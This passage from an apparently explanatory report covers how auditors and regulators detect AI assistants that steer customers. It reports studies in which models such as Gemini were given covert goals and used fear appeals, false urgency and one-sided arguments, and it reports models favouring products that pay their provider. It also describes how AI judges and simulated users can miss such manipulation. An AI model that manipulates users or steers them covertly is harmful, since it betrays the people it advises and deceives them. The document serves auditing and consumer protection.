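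To measure how often Gemini used manipulative tactics, Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge look for eight of them, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when it was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal. The judge examined only the public-policy conversations, because the researchers had validated it only on those. So the study doesn't show which tactics Gemini used in finance, where it changed the most minds.

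Using more tactics didn't consistently bring more success. In public policy, Gemini used them more than three times as often when told to, yet none of the four outcomes differed reliably from when it wasn't told to. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while attacks on an out-group and doubts about outside sources were associated with more. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

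Auditors therefore need to count manipulative tactics and measure how many people change their minds. The tactic count is a poor predictor of how many will, and a trial that records only changed minds can't show whether people were persuaded by a good argument or by fear.

The list of tactics also doesn't include omitting information, which matters for finance. An assistant that mentioned Fund A's low purchase charge but not its exit charge could score zero. The judge is also less reliable on subtle cases. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. On a small sample of these difficult examples, its agreement with experts was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

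Participants' ratings would not have helped auditors detect the manipulation. In finance, participants rated Gemini's balance 3.56 out of 5 when it had only a hidden goal and 3.47 when it had instructions to manipulate. They were equally likely in both cases to believe that its priority was helping them decide well.

### Benchmarks and simulated users

Trials with thousands of people are slow and expensive. A benchmark, which scores a model's replies to a fixed set of prompts, is much cheaper. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts meant to draw out six dark patterns, such as favoring the developer's own products, faking friendship to keep the user around, and quietly changing the meaning of a text the user wanted rephrased. AI judges found these patterns in 48% of replies from 14 models, and the rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%.

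*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is an extended version with 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. Nearly 40 models showed a dark pattern in about 28% of replies in Chinese and 29% in English. These rates are lower than the original benchmark's 48%, but they don't show that models became more honest, because the prompts, categories and models all changed. In English, the rate ranged from 11.7% for Claude Opus 4 to 43.6% for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Developers have since released newer models.

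The category closest to financial advice is what Liu and colleagues call asymmetry abuse, in which the user admits to knowing little about a subject and the model exploits this to recommend something that benefits its developer or a third party. This happened in 17.8% of replies. The prompts are designed to provoke bad behavior, so the figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary beginners get such advice.

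Benchmarks usually test a model rather than the product a customer uses. Kran and colleagues couldn't systematically test the private system prompts that companies add to their chatbots. A model with a good score could still steer every customer to Fund A after a bank adds one sentence to its instructions. Kran and colleagues also drew their categories mainly from the incentives of subscription services.

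Auditors who check only single replies also miss pressure that builds up over a conversation. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 four-turn scenarios, 200 of them about consumer choices such as where to put a pension. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the user and also scored each of 15 tactics from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, significantly more than the other models, which included GPT-5.4.

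In this benchmark, simulated users resisted less when the assistant was more manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.89. This pattern is much more consistent than the mixed results from real people in Google DeepMind's studies. One likely reason is that GPT-4o both rated the manipulation and wrote the user's part, and a model that classifies a tactic as manipulative may also write the user's replies as if the tactic had worked. The correlation also uses averages for each model and type of scenario, which hide most of the variation between conversations.

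Yue and colleagues also instructed GPT-5.4 to push users toward a particular outcome, and the simulated user's resistance hardly changed. They take this as a sign of strong safety training. But in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the same model moved real investors toward an assigned ranking of stocks, particularly when it had information about their lives. The two studies measured different things, so a bank should not treat the first result as evidence that a sales assistant is safe.

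The choice of simulated user can change a result substantially. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested one AI agent on 375 business tasks and changed only the model that played the user. The agent's average score moved by 15.2 points. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the simulated user had broken its instructions, most often by giving away information before the agent asked for it. This is a serious flaw in an audit of personalization, because a simulated customer might announce in her first message a fear of poverty that a real customer might never mention.

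*Lost in Simulation* (2026), which compared human and simulated users on retail tasks, concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found manipulative responses more than twice as often in simulated conversations as in real ones: 64.5% against 30.3% when the model was instructed to manipulate, and 22.3% against 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Simulated users are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many customers a system would harm, but they are still useful for finding failures cheaply and for running tests that would be unethical with people.

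### Paired tests

An auditor can test whether payment affects an assistant's advice by asking for the same advice twice and changing only the payment. The method comes from hiring studies in which researchers sent employers pairs of applications that differed in one characteristic, such as the applicant's name. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) explains why it works. In real recommendations, a product that pays more may also be more popular or better, so payment may not be the reason the assistant recommends it. When the auditor assigns the payment at random, only the payment can explain a consistent difference.

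Suppose an auditor invents 200 customers who each invest between $60 and $500 a month. Fund A charges $1 per purchase and 3% at the end, and Fund B charges $2 and 1%, so B is better for all of them. The assistant advises each customer twice. In one run, the auditor tells it in its instructions that both funds pay the provider the same amount, and in the other that A pays more.

| | Recommends A when A pays more | Recommends B when A pays more |
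|---|---|---|
| **Recommends A when pay is equal** | 14 | 4 |
| **Recommends B when pay is equal** | 30 | 152 |

The assistant recommends A to 18 customers (9%) when pay is equal and to 44 (22%) when A pays more, a gap of 13 percentage points.

Only the customers whose recommendation changed contribute to the gap. Call the number who switched to A b, the number who switched away from it c, and the number of pairs n. Then

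gap = (b − c) / n = (30 − 4) / 200 = 0.13,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(34 − 3.38) / 200 ≈ 0.028.

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.6 to 18.4 points. Language models give somewhat different answers each time, which can explain the four customers who switched away from A. If payment had no effect, switches in the two directions would be about equally common, and a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 4 would occur about six times in a million. An auditor with a larger budget could run 20,000 pairs, which would reduce the margin of error to about half a point if the proportions stayed the same.

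The average gap doesn't show which customers are most affected. Suppose 50 of the 200 customers described themselves as beginners, and the gap was 40 points among them (20 customers) and 4 points among the other 150 (6 customers). The overall gap would still be 13 points. A system that had learned to recognize persuadable customers would produce this pattern, so the auditor should vary the customer as well as the payment.

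Changing details about the customer takes more judgment, because good advice often depends on who is asking. If the auditor lowers the monthly investment from $100 to $40, the assistant should switch from B to A, since A is then cheaper. An investor who needs her money next year should get different advice from one who needs it in thirty years. But if the auditor changes only the customer's gender, or replaces "I know how fund fees work" with "I'm new to this", the better fund stays the same, so the recommendation shouldn't get worse, though the assistant can give the beginner a simpler explanation.

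An auditor should check whether the changed fact gives the customer a reason to choose differently, and a payment to the provider doesn't. If the payment comes out of her charges, those charges already count against the fund, so the auditor has to hold them fixed while changing the payment. A provider could justify earning money from funds in general by arguing that it keeps the assistant free for customers, but that doesn't make A a better fund for this woman. When two funds are equally good for her, favoring the one that pays the provider more leaves her no worse off, so an auditor should count such cases separately.

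*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) applied the paired method to travel advice. A simulated traveler considered the same holiday package twice, once after a message from an AI agent instructed to maximize commission and once after a plain statement of the price, commission and extras. Over 143 pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points. The traveler accepted only after the sales message in 12 pairs and only after the plain statement in one. Liu chose packages close to the traveler's limit, where a message could change the decision, so the effect over all bookings would be smaller.

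Companies already run a kind of paired comparison when they test which message sells more. As Liu points out, these tests can't detect steering, because sales rise whether a message helps the customer find a better match or pushes her into a worse one. To detect steering, the auditor also has to know which option is better for the customer.

Paired tests can also miss manipulation, because the result can depend on how the request is worded. *Just Ask for a Table* found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, but 0% of the time when the user asked for a comparison. An auditor who always asked for comparisons would conclude that the assistant was unbiased, so test requests should sound like those of real customers, including vague and hurried ones.

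The bias may also enter before the assistant makes its choice. A booking system first retrieves some hotels, then assembles a shortlist, then picks one, and *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* tests only the last step. If a bank's search tool never retrieves Fund B, the assistant can choose impartially from the funds it is given and still never recommend B. And if the provider has trained its assistant on past sales of A, the instructions may not mention payment, so the auditor has no payment instruction to change. The auditor can instead swap the funds' names while keeping their charges in place. If the assistant recommends "A" whether that name is on the cheaper fund or the more expensive one, it is responding to the name.

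### Company records

Auditors can test an assistant with invented customers to learn what it could do, then use the company's own records to find out what it did. Three sets of records are especially useful: logs of the company's experiments with different messages, documents describing what the system optimizes for, and data on what customers bought and what happened to their money.

Suppose a bank tried two messages on 10,000 randomly chosen customers each, and each message led 1,000 people to buy a fund. Judged by sales, the messages would be equally effective. An auditor who also had each buyer's monthly payment could work out which fund was better for that buyer, and might find that 600 buyers had chosen the worse fund after the first message and 150 after the second. Because the bank chose the groups at random, the first message would be the likely cause of the extra 450 mistakes. The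 auditor could identify a problem with the wording without having to decide whether it was manipulative.

Without random assignment, the conclusion is weaker because the customers who saw the first message might already have been less experienced. The method is also of little use for preference-sensitive decisions, and an audit of buyers misses people whom a bad pitch discouraged from investing at all.

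Auditors can examine an assistant's optimization targets before anyone is harmed. If a company rewarded its assistant for sales and never measured customers' costs, an auditor has good reason to look for steering even if the transcripts seem fine. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) calls for independent reviews of training and evaluation, in which developers would have to justify in writing any choice that put engagement ahead of users' interests. It argues that correcting one bad behavior doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the developer still gains from engagement and controls the next version.

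Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations is one of the largest audits of a company's logs so far. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. Automated tools classified the conversations and summarized groups of them, so the researchers didn't have to read private chats. The most common severe risk, distortion of a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

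The study also shows how much information auditors can lack even with access to a company's internal data. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they usually couldn't tell whether someone had followed the advice. Their classifiers made mistakes, and some summaries didn't match the conversations. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers had to study changes over time using conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer. Problems became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

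A bank can link an assistant's message to a purchase, and that purchase to the customer's balance years later.

### What outside auditors need

An outside auditor can run some paired tests as an ordinary customer, but can't see the hidden instructions or change what a fund pays. A proper test needs a copy of the whole product, including its system prompt, search tools and saved memories, and permission to run thousands of invented customers through it. Access to the underlying model alone isn't enough. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT's behavior in the chat interface with its behavior through the API, the connection for software developers, which is the version researchers almost always test.

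Auditors also need the complete experiment logs, including the versions a company tried and dropped, because a company that chooses which experiments to hand over could leave out the worst. And they need to be free to report what they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that an auditor's pay never depend on the audit's result, that lead auditors own no shares in the company, and that people wait for a period before moving between the auditor and the company.

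Auditors would learn the most from records that link a customer's conversations to her bank balance, debts and purchases, but few people would want an outside firm to hold those records. Auditors could instead analyze the data on the company's own systems and take away only totals. They would still need to check a sample of real conversations, with permission, because automated summaries can be wrong. Auditors who see only averages will also probably miss harm to a small group, such as when only 2% of customers get the harmful version, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

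Audit results also go out of date. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) retested newer models on requests to promote things like radicalization. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. A bank's assistant can change even faster, because a new system prompt or sales target can alter its advice overnight while the model stays the same. The bank would have to repeat the main tests after each such change and keep old versions of the assistant, so that an auditor investigating a complaint from March could test the version customers used then.

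Auditors can calculate the expected loss from a dominated option on the day of the sale, even if the harm takes decades to appear. For example, they can work out what an extra half a percentage point in annual fees will cost over thirty years. For choices without a right answer, a company could give a small random group of customers an assistant with no sales goal and compare their trading, fees and returns with those of other customers over several years.

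Any such comparison requires records that last as long as the investment. A woman who invests in a pension fund at 35 may discover a shortfall at 65, long after the company has deleted her conversations to protect her privacy. The company could keep a much smaller record of each recommendation: the options the assistant considered, their charges, what the provider earned from each, the facts it used about her, and the version of the system that gave the advice.

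## What enforcement cases have established

Regulators can demand internal records that outside auditors usually lack. In some cases against financial companies, those records became the main evidence of what a company knew about its product. Most of the cases ended in settlements, in which the company accepts a penalty and typically neither admits nor denies the allegations. Settlements are therefore better evidence of what a regulator was prepared to allege than of what a court would have found.

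### Robinhood's app in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts case against Robinhood began in 2020 and ended in January 2024 with a consent order, a settlement that the regulator issues as a binding order. The Massachusetts Securities Division's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial LLC* (2024) reports that, for part of the period, the median customer was about 31 years old and the median account held about $240. Robinhood approved nearly 72,000 Massachusetts residents for options trading, and about two thirds of them had reported limited or no investment experience.

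When a new Robinhood customer opened the app, one of the first things she might see was a list of stocks popular with other users. She could also browse longer lists, including the 100 most popular stocks. After putting money into her account, she might get two notifications, each sent only once. One had the words "Choosing stocks is hard" and a flexed biceps emoji, and linked to the stocks whose prices were changing most. The other asked if she was having trouble deciding what to buy and linked to the 100 most popular stocks. Both reached beginners when they had money to invest and perhaps no plan, and neither list was based on whether a stock suited the customer.

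Robinhood showed customers digital confetti after their first trade. New customers revealed a free share on a scratch-off image, and Robinhood named Microsoft, Visa and Apple as possible prizes, although the chance of getting one of them was low. People waiting for a cash management account could move up the waiting list by tapping a picture of a debit card up to 1,000 times a day. After the thousandth tap, Robinhood invited them to return the next day if they were "feeling tappy".

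The Division's evidence about trading concerned a small group. More than 200 customers with no reported investment experience averaged at least five trades a day. At least 25 of them made 15 or more a day, and some averaged between 58 and 92. Those 25 customers made 125,790 trades, about 5,000 each. Robinhood had about 487,000 accounts in Massachusetts just before the first complaint, so 200 customers would be roughly one in 2,400.

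The order contains no figures for these customers' losses and no comparison with similar people who never got the notifications. The experiments on app features make it plausible that lists and notifications added some trades, but someone who trades 58 times a day might well trade that often in an app without them.

### What the order found and changed

The Massachusetts Securities Division charged Robinhood with unethical conduct and failure to supervise. The first charge was based on the state's requirement that brokers observe "high standards of commercial honor". In its order, the Division faulted Robinhood for launching app features without procedures reasonably designed to supervise them and protect customers. It made no finding that confetti or popularity lists caused anyone to trade.

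Much of the order concerns options approvals, outages and a data breach rather than engagement. Robinhood had approved options accounts for people under 21 who claimed more than three years' experience trading options, and for applicants it had rejected minutes earlier. Outages in March 2020 kept customers from trading on days when prices moved sharply. In November 2021, a caller posing as Robinhood human resources staff got an employee to install remote-access software and obtained names, email addresses or phone numbers for about 117,000 people in Massachusetts.

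Robinhood admitted the facts about the breach but neither admitted nor denied those about the engagement features, the options approvals and the outages. The $7.5 million fine is a single sum for all these matters, so nobody can tell how much of it was for the features.

Under the order, Robinhood must tell Massachusetts customers when a list is based on its own users' activity, and must remove emojis from the steps of a transaction. It may not bring back the tapping game, confetti or other celebrations tied to how often people trade, features that mimic games of chance, or general notifications promoting particular lists. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review, among other things, how it uses lists and engagement features with inexperienced customers. Robinhood had already dropped the confetti and scratch-off tickets by April 2021 and the two notifications by January 2022,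 so for those features the order mainly prevents their return.

Robinhood kept its popularity lists, with a label. The label may correct the impression that a stock popular on Robinhood is popular everywhere, but customers may still buy a stock simply because it is on the list. The ban on notifications is also narrow, since it covers only "generalized" ones that promote a list. It does not cover a message about a customer's own holdings, and it would not cover a suggestion that an AI assistant made in conversation. The consultant's review could still cover such messages, but the explicit bans mostly concern features that looked the same to everyone.

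Robinhood and outside lawyers read the order differently. A Robinhood spokesperson quoted in InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges* (2024) denied that any part of the app had ever been "gamified". Robinhood says that the settlement concerns past supervisory practices, and that the order doesn't find that the features themselves broke the regulations or the state's fiduciary rule, or that they had a bad influence on customers. *Game Over*, a commentary by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, says the regulator's position is that the features violated the fiduciary rule.

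Robinhood's reading is closer to the text on the fiduciary rule, because neither charge cites that rule. But the order also bans several features outright, which would be a strange remedy if only the procedures around them were at fault.

Under one clause, the order isn't meant to be a final order based on violations of laws against "fraudulent, manipulative, or deceptive conduct". This protects Robinhood from automatic disqualification from certain kinds of securities business. The order leaves open whether the company engaged in manipulation.

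### Whether a popularity list is a recommendation

While the case was under way, Robinhood sued to strike down the fiduciary rule, which Massachusetts had adopted in March 2020 to hold brokers to a fiduciary duty when they give investment advice or recommendations. A lower court ruled that the state's chief securities regulator had exceeded his powers. In August 2023, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, reversed that decision in *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth* (2023).

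The court held that state law gave the official broad power to define unethical conduct, and that the federal rule for brokers, Regulation Best Interest, didn't prevent states from setting stricter requirements. It relied on evidence that investors confuse brokers with advisers, partly because brokers now offer more advice than they used to. It also noted the incentive that payment for order flow gives brokers.

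A duty that applies to recommendations protects app users only if the app makes recommendations. The state argued that lists such as "100 Most Popular" and prompts to trade amounted to recommendations. Robinhood replied that its customers direct their own investments and that it recommends nothing. The Supreme Judicial Court treated this as a factual dispute and sent the case back without deciding it. The case settled five months later, before any judge had ruled on the question.

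A company has a much weaker defense when its AI assistant tells a woman with $100 a month to invest that she should buy Fund A than when it publishes a list of popular funds, because the assistant is recommending one product to one person. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as an assistant that offers three funds "to consider" and always puts the same one first.

### Cash that earned money for the adviser

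A robo-adviser can have a conflict of interest even if it sends no persuasive messages. In September 2019, Ally Invest began to offer a robo-adviser account with no advisory fee, partly to attract novice investors. It kept 30% of each account in cash and invested the rest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026) describes how the cash earned money for Ally's group. An outside firm held the cash and deposited it at various banks, including Ally's own, which lent it out. The firm also passed part of the interest it received to Ally Invest's sister brokerage.

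Suppose Ally's companies earned 2% a year on the cash. If 30% of an account was in cash, they would earn 0.6% of the account's value, or $60 a year on a $10,000 account. If the client could have earned that interest herself, her "free" account would cost her as much as one with a 0.6% fee.

Ally told clients that the cash was a buffer against risk. This was not an outright lie, because Ally had considered several factors in choosing 30%. But it did not tell them that it had picked the figure partly to make up for the missing fee. The omission resembles the one-sided argument for Fund A.

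Ally also told clients that it based its portfolio management on Modern Portfolio Theory, a mathematical method of seeking the highest expected return for a given level of risk. But it used the method only for the other 70% of the account. For three years, Ally recommended this account by default to anyone opening a robo-adviser account.

The SEC charged Ally with breaching its fiduciary duty by failing to disclose these facts fully and fairly. The provision it used requires only negligence, so the SEC can bring such a case involving AI without showing that anyone intended to mislead clients.

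Without admitting or denying the findings, Ally agreed in March 2026 to pay a $500,000 fine and send every affected client a copy of the order. The fine is about $6 for each of Ally's nearly 80,000 advisory clients, some of whom may never have had one of these accounts. The money goes to the US Treasury, and the SEC ordered no compensation for clients.

The SEC also did not tell Ally to hold less cash. Ally had disclosed the conflict in August 2025, and the order does not prevent it from keeping the 30% allocation. The SEC never decided whether holding so much cash was bad for clients, which is hard to settle because cash lowers both risk and expected returns. The law firm McDermott points out in *SEC charges firm for alleged conflicts disclosure failures* that the agency brought no charges against individuals or over Ally's compliance procedures. Another law firm, Stradley Ronon, notes that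 all but one of the fiduciary cases the SEC has brought under its chair, Paul Atkins, have rested on the duty to disclose conflicts.

An earlier case against three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab had stronger evidence of harm. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients between 2015 and 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. Its own analysis showed that in most market conditions, the cash would lower their returns even at the same level of risk. Portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab's bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

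The Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million for harmed clients, consisting of about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty. They also had to hire a consultant to review how they described and marketed the product. Like Ally, they neither admitted nor denied the findings. The charges again concerned what Schwab had told clients, so the case didn't establish how much cash a robo-adviser may hold for its own benefit once it has disclosed the reason.

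An auditor who checked only how these companies talked to individual customers would probably have missed the conflicts, because the companies steered customers through the portfolio itself. At Ally, this steering was also the least personalized part of the product, since every client in these accounts got the same 30%.

### Credit Karma's own tests

Credit Karma lets people check their credit scores for free and uses what it knows about them to recommend other companies' credit cards and loans. In *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022), the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company held more than 2,500 data points on each member and that, from at least February 2018 to April 2021, it told many members they were "pre-approved" for a card when no lender had approved them. For many of these offers, lenders turned down almost a third of applicants. Applying usually triggered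 a check that could lower the applicant's credit score, so some people ended up with no card and a worse score.

Credit Karma compared telling members they were "pre-approved" with telling them they had "excellent" odds of approval. "Pre-approved" got more clicks, though the size of the difference is withheld from the public complaint. A higher click rate doesn't prove deception on its own, because an honest message also gets more clicks if it is clearer. But an internal document attributed the extra clicks to the "certainty" the claim gave people, and the lenders' rejections showed that this certainty was false.

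The company also warned customer service staff in its training materials to expect questions from people whom lenders had rejected after a "pre-approved" offer. One support employee agreed with a complaining customer that "pre-approved" ought to mean what it says. The emails contained a disclaimer, but some put it in fine print more than 20 lines below the first "Apply now" link.

The FTC charged Credit Karma with one count of deception, alleging that its claims were false, misleading or unsupported. Credit Karma paid $3 million for consumers and agreed not to make misleading claims about approval or its likelihood. In the settlement, it neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but The Well News' *FTC Accuses Credit Karma of Making False Claims* reports that it "fundamentally disagrees" with them.

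The FTC's final order, *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC*, also requires the company to keep records of relevant tests and behavioral research created over the next five years. An auditor looking for steering would want these records. But a company that fears a similar order might test less, or record less about why a message worked.

The personal data played little part in the legal case. "Pre-approved" would have been just as false in an email sent to everyone, and the FTC left open whether targeting people with their own credit data was unfair in itself. But the data make the company's position harder to defend. For some offers, lenders rejected roughly a quarter of applicants because of problems such as bankruptcies or short credit histories. The company had members' credit information and might have been able to check for these problems first.

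Similar questions about how an assistant describes a user's chances could arise if OpenAI adds credit card applications to ChatGPT.

### Ontario's compliance review

A regulator can also examine engagement features without accusing any company of breaking the law. On October 22, 2025, the Ontario Securities Commission published Staff Notice 33-760, which reports on a review of online investing platforms (robo-advisers, online dealers and crypto platforms). Staff checked whether the firms' use of digital engagement practices complied with existing securities rules, according to Mondo Visione's *Ontario Securities Commission Releases Findings On Digital Engagement Practices In Online Investing* (2025).

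The notice defines these practices broadly. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, they include behavioral techniques, "differential marketing" and gamification, whether or not the firm meant to influence anyone. Because the definition doesn't require intent, it could also cover tactics that an assistant learned in training.

OSC staff found that platforms commonly used notifications, reward programs, lists of trending assets and in-app games, according to Wealth Professional's *OSC asks*. Investment Executive's *OSC flags concerns with firms’ digital tactics* reports that some platforms used troubling practices to drive trading, while others used similar tools to encourage long-term investing. The OSC responded with guidance recommending, for instance, that firms develop policies and procedures for these features, according to Lexpert's *Ontario securities regulator shares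 guidance on digital engagement practices in online investing*.

A supervisory review like this can raise a concern before anyone has to prove a violation. The Massachusetts case, by contrast, took more than three years, and Robinhood had abandoned the most notorious features well before the case ended. But a firm can ignore guidance without penalty unless the regulator later brings a case under an existing rule, and the review does not establish that any particular feature is illegal.

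### State cases against AI companies

US state attorneys general have begun to apply older laws on deceptive practices, licensing, privacy and advertising to AI products, according to an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke described in PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). One priority is products marketed as replacements for licensed professionals, including financial advisers. The firm's leading example is Pennsylvania's action against the chatbot company Character.AI.

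Licensing law could be a simple way to act against a chatbot marketed as a financial adviser. The state would need to show that the product offered a service requiring a license, but not how it persuaded anyone. But a license doesn't make advice impartial. Ally Invest was a registered adviser the whole time it failed to disclose its conflict of interest.

Character.AI has also faced a joint investigation by several states. Some of its chatbot characters presented themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors, and the company collected private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. The investigation identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked the court handling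 the company's bankruptcy to protect users in any sale. A buyer of such conversations would learn in detail what worries each user, which could be very useful for personalized persuasion.

The largest group of cases is against OpenAI. In October 2026, attorneys general in eight states sued the company, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, and that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia, as AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports. Arizona seems to focus its case on false assurances, judging by the title of its Attorney General's Office announcement, *Attorney General Mayes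 Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the suit to serve as a model for other plaintiffs and to show lawmakers which chatbot behaviors they might ban, whether or not Florida wins.

California went further in November 2026, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance as well as making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably endangers the public, and it doesn't require a false statement. If a court accepted the claim for a chatbot, states could challenge how a product behaves as well as what its maker says about it.

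The claims in all of these suits against OpenAI are still allegations, and those announced center on safety, health and children. So far, the suits are weak precedents for a case about an assistant that steers adults toward an expensive fund.

### Steering without a false statement

Authorities have acted against false claims, undisclosed conflicts and poor supervision more readily than against manipulation itself. One reason is that they could check the first three against records: the lenders' rejections, the interest paid to Ally's sister company, and Robinhood's written procedures. To prove manipulation, they would also have had to show how a feature affected customers' reasoning. The newer state cases haven't changed this, though California's nuisance claim might.

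The FTC brings familiar legal charges even when it uses the language of manipulation. It called Credit Karma's design a dark pattern but charged the company with deception. In its advice to businesses about the case, the FTC (2022) said illegal dark patterns have deception or unfairness in common. Robinhood's largest payment in these matters also concerned conventional failings. In 2021, it agreed to pay $70 million to settle allegations by Finra, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, about misleading information, outages and improper options approvals. That settlement covered customers nationwide, so its size can't be compared directly with the Massachusetts fine.

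This approach could miss much of the steering in the messages promoting Fund A. The false deadline would be the easiest to challenge, since a regulator could prove that the low purchase charge never expired. The one-sided argument for the fund might count as deception because it hides the exit charge. But a case like the one against Ally, which relied on an undisclosed conflict, would be much weaker because the provider had already told the woman that it earned more from A. In the two-fund experiment, telling investors about the bank's interest gave them almost no protection, which suggests that a provider could satisfy a disclosure rule and continue steering them.

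The fear appeal would be the hardest to challenge, because it is neither false nor hidden. A regulator might still build a case from the provider's tests if they showed that most of the people the message persuaded to buy A would have been better off with B. The FTC used Credit Karma's tests to show that the company knew why a false claim worked, but no regulator in these cases used such tests against a true message.

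## Labels, friction and other safeguards built into products

Providers that don't want to mislead customers can build safeguards such as labels, delays, cost comparisons and privacy settings into their products. Users may like a safeguard that doesn't change their decisions, but it doesn't protect them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), summarizing earlier experiments, notes that disclosing AI's role in content often changes how people rate the content more readily than what they select or share.

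A safeguard should also leave people able to use good advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studies advice from several AIs at once, measures how often people keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong and how often they drop a wrong one when the AI is right. A customer who ignored everything her bank's assistant told her would keep her wrong answers as well as her right ones.

### Saying what the chatbot is for

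The simplest safeguard is a sentence telling users that they are talking to an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has generally required this since August 2, 2026. In the week before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether such a label makes people harder to persuade (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They asked 1,500 UK adults for their views on one of 60 policies, then had them chat for two to six rounds with a chatbot presented as outreach from a campaign for the policy. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.

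A third of participants saw no label. Another third saw a card saying that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot and not a person, and a banner repeated this during the chat. The rest saw a card that also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. Their banner added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's goal and instructions. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the AI label bigger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but it gave them little new information. In every group, 98% to 99% said they had been talking to an AI, and almost 30% of the people who saw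 no label wrongly remembered one.

The longer card did give people new information. Those who saw it silently argued back more and rated the chatbot as more manipulative and about five points colder, though they weren't significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group with no label, so they weren't resisting by leaving early, although in real life many might never start the conversation.

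The remaining 6.3 points don't necessarily mean the safeguard failed. The chatbot argued with facts, and someone who learns a relevant fact may have good reason to change her mind. For the same reason, halving the effect isn't entirely a benefit. The experiment can't show whether people rejected only the weak arguments or discounted all of them.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested only one model and one style of persuasion, on policies they chose because an earlier study had found people persuadable on them. Their card combined the chatbot's goal, its method and its orders to hide something, so it is unclear which part worked. The orders might alarm people more than the goal does. The effect may also wear off as people get used to such cards.

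The card's biggest practical problem is that it depends on an honest deployer. The researchers wrote it and knew it was true. A bank could describe its assistant's purpose as "helping you invest". If the assistant had learned from sales data to favor Fund A, there would be no written instruction to quote on the card. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

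A general warning about AI persuasion may work about as well as a more specific one. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which a model mostly argued against the participant's own position. Some participants first read that companies or others can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. This warning cut the change in opinion by about 46%. Adding which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference. General trust in AI didn't fall significantly. Training people may also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played a language model going through training became less susceptible to AI persuasion.

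A general warning would also appear above honest advice. If it weakened good and bad recommendations equally, it would help only customers who would have been better off with no advice. Disclosing intent avoids much of this problem, because a provider that isn't pushing a product has no sales instruction to disclose.

Intent disclosure might also change what providers do. People who saw the full card found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A bank required to display "This assistant has been told to recommend Fund A" might delete the instruction instead.

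### Why disclosure did less for books and funds

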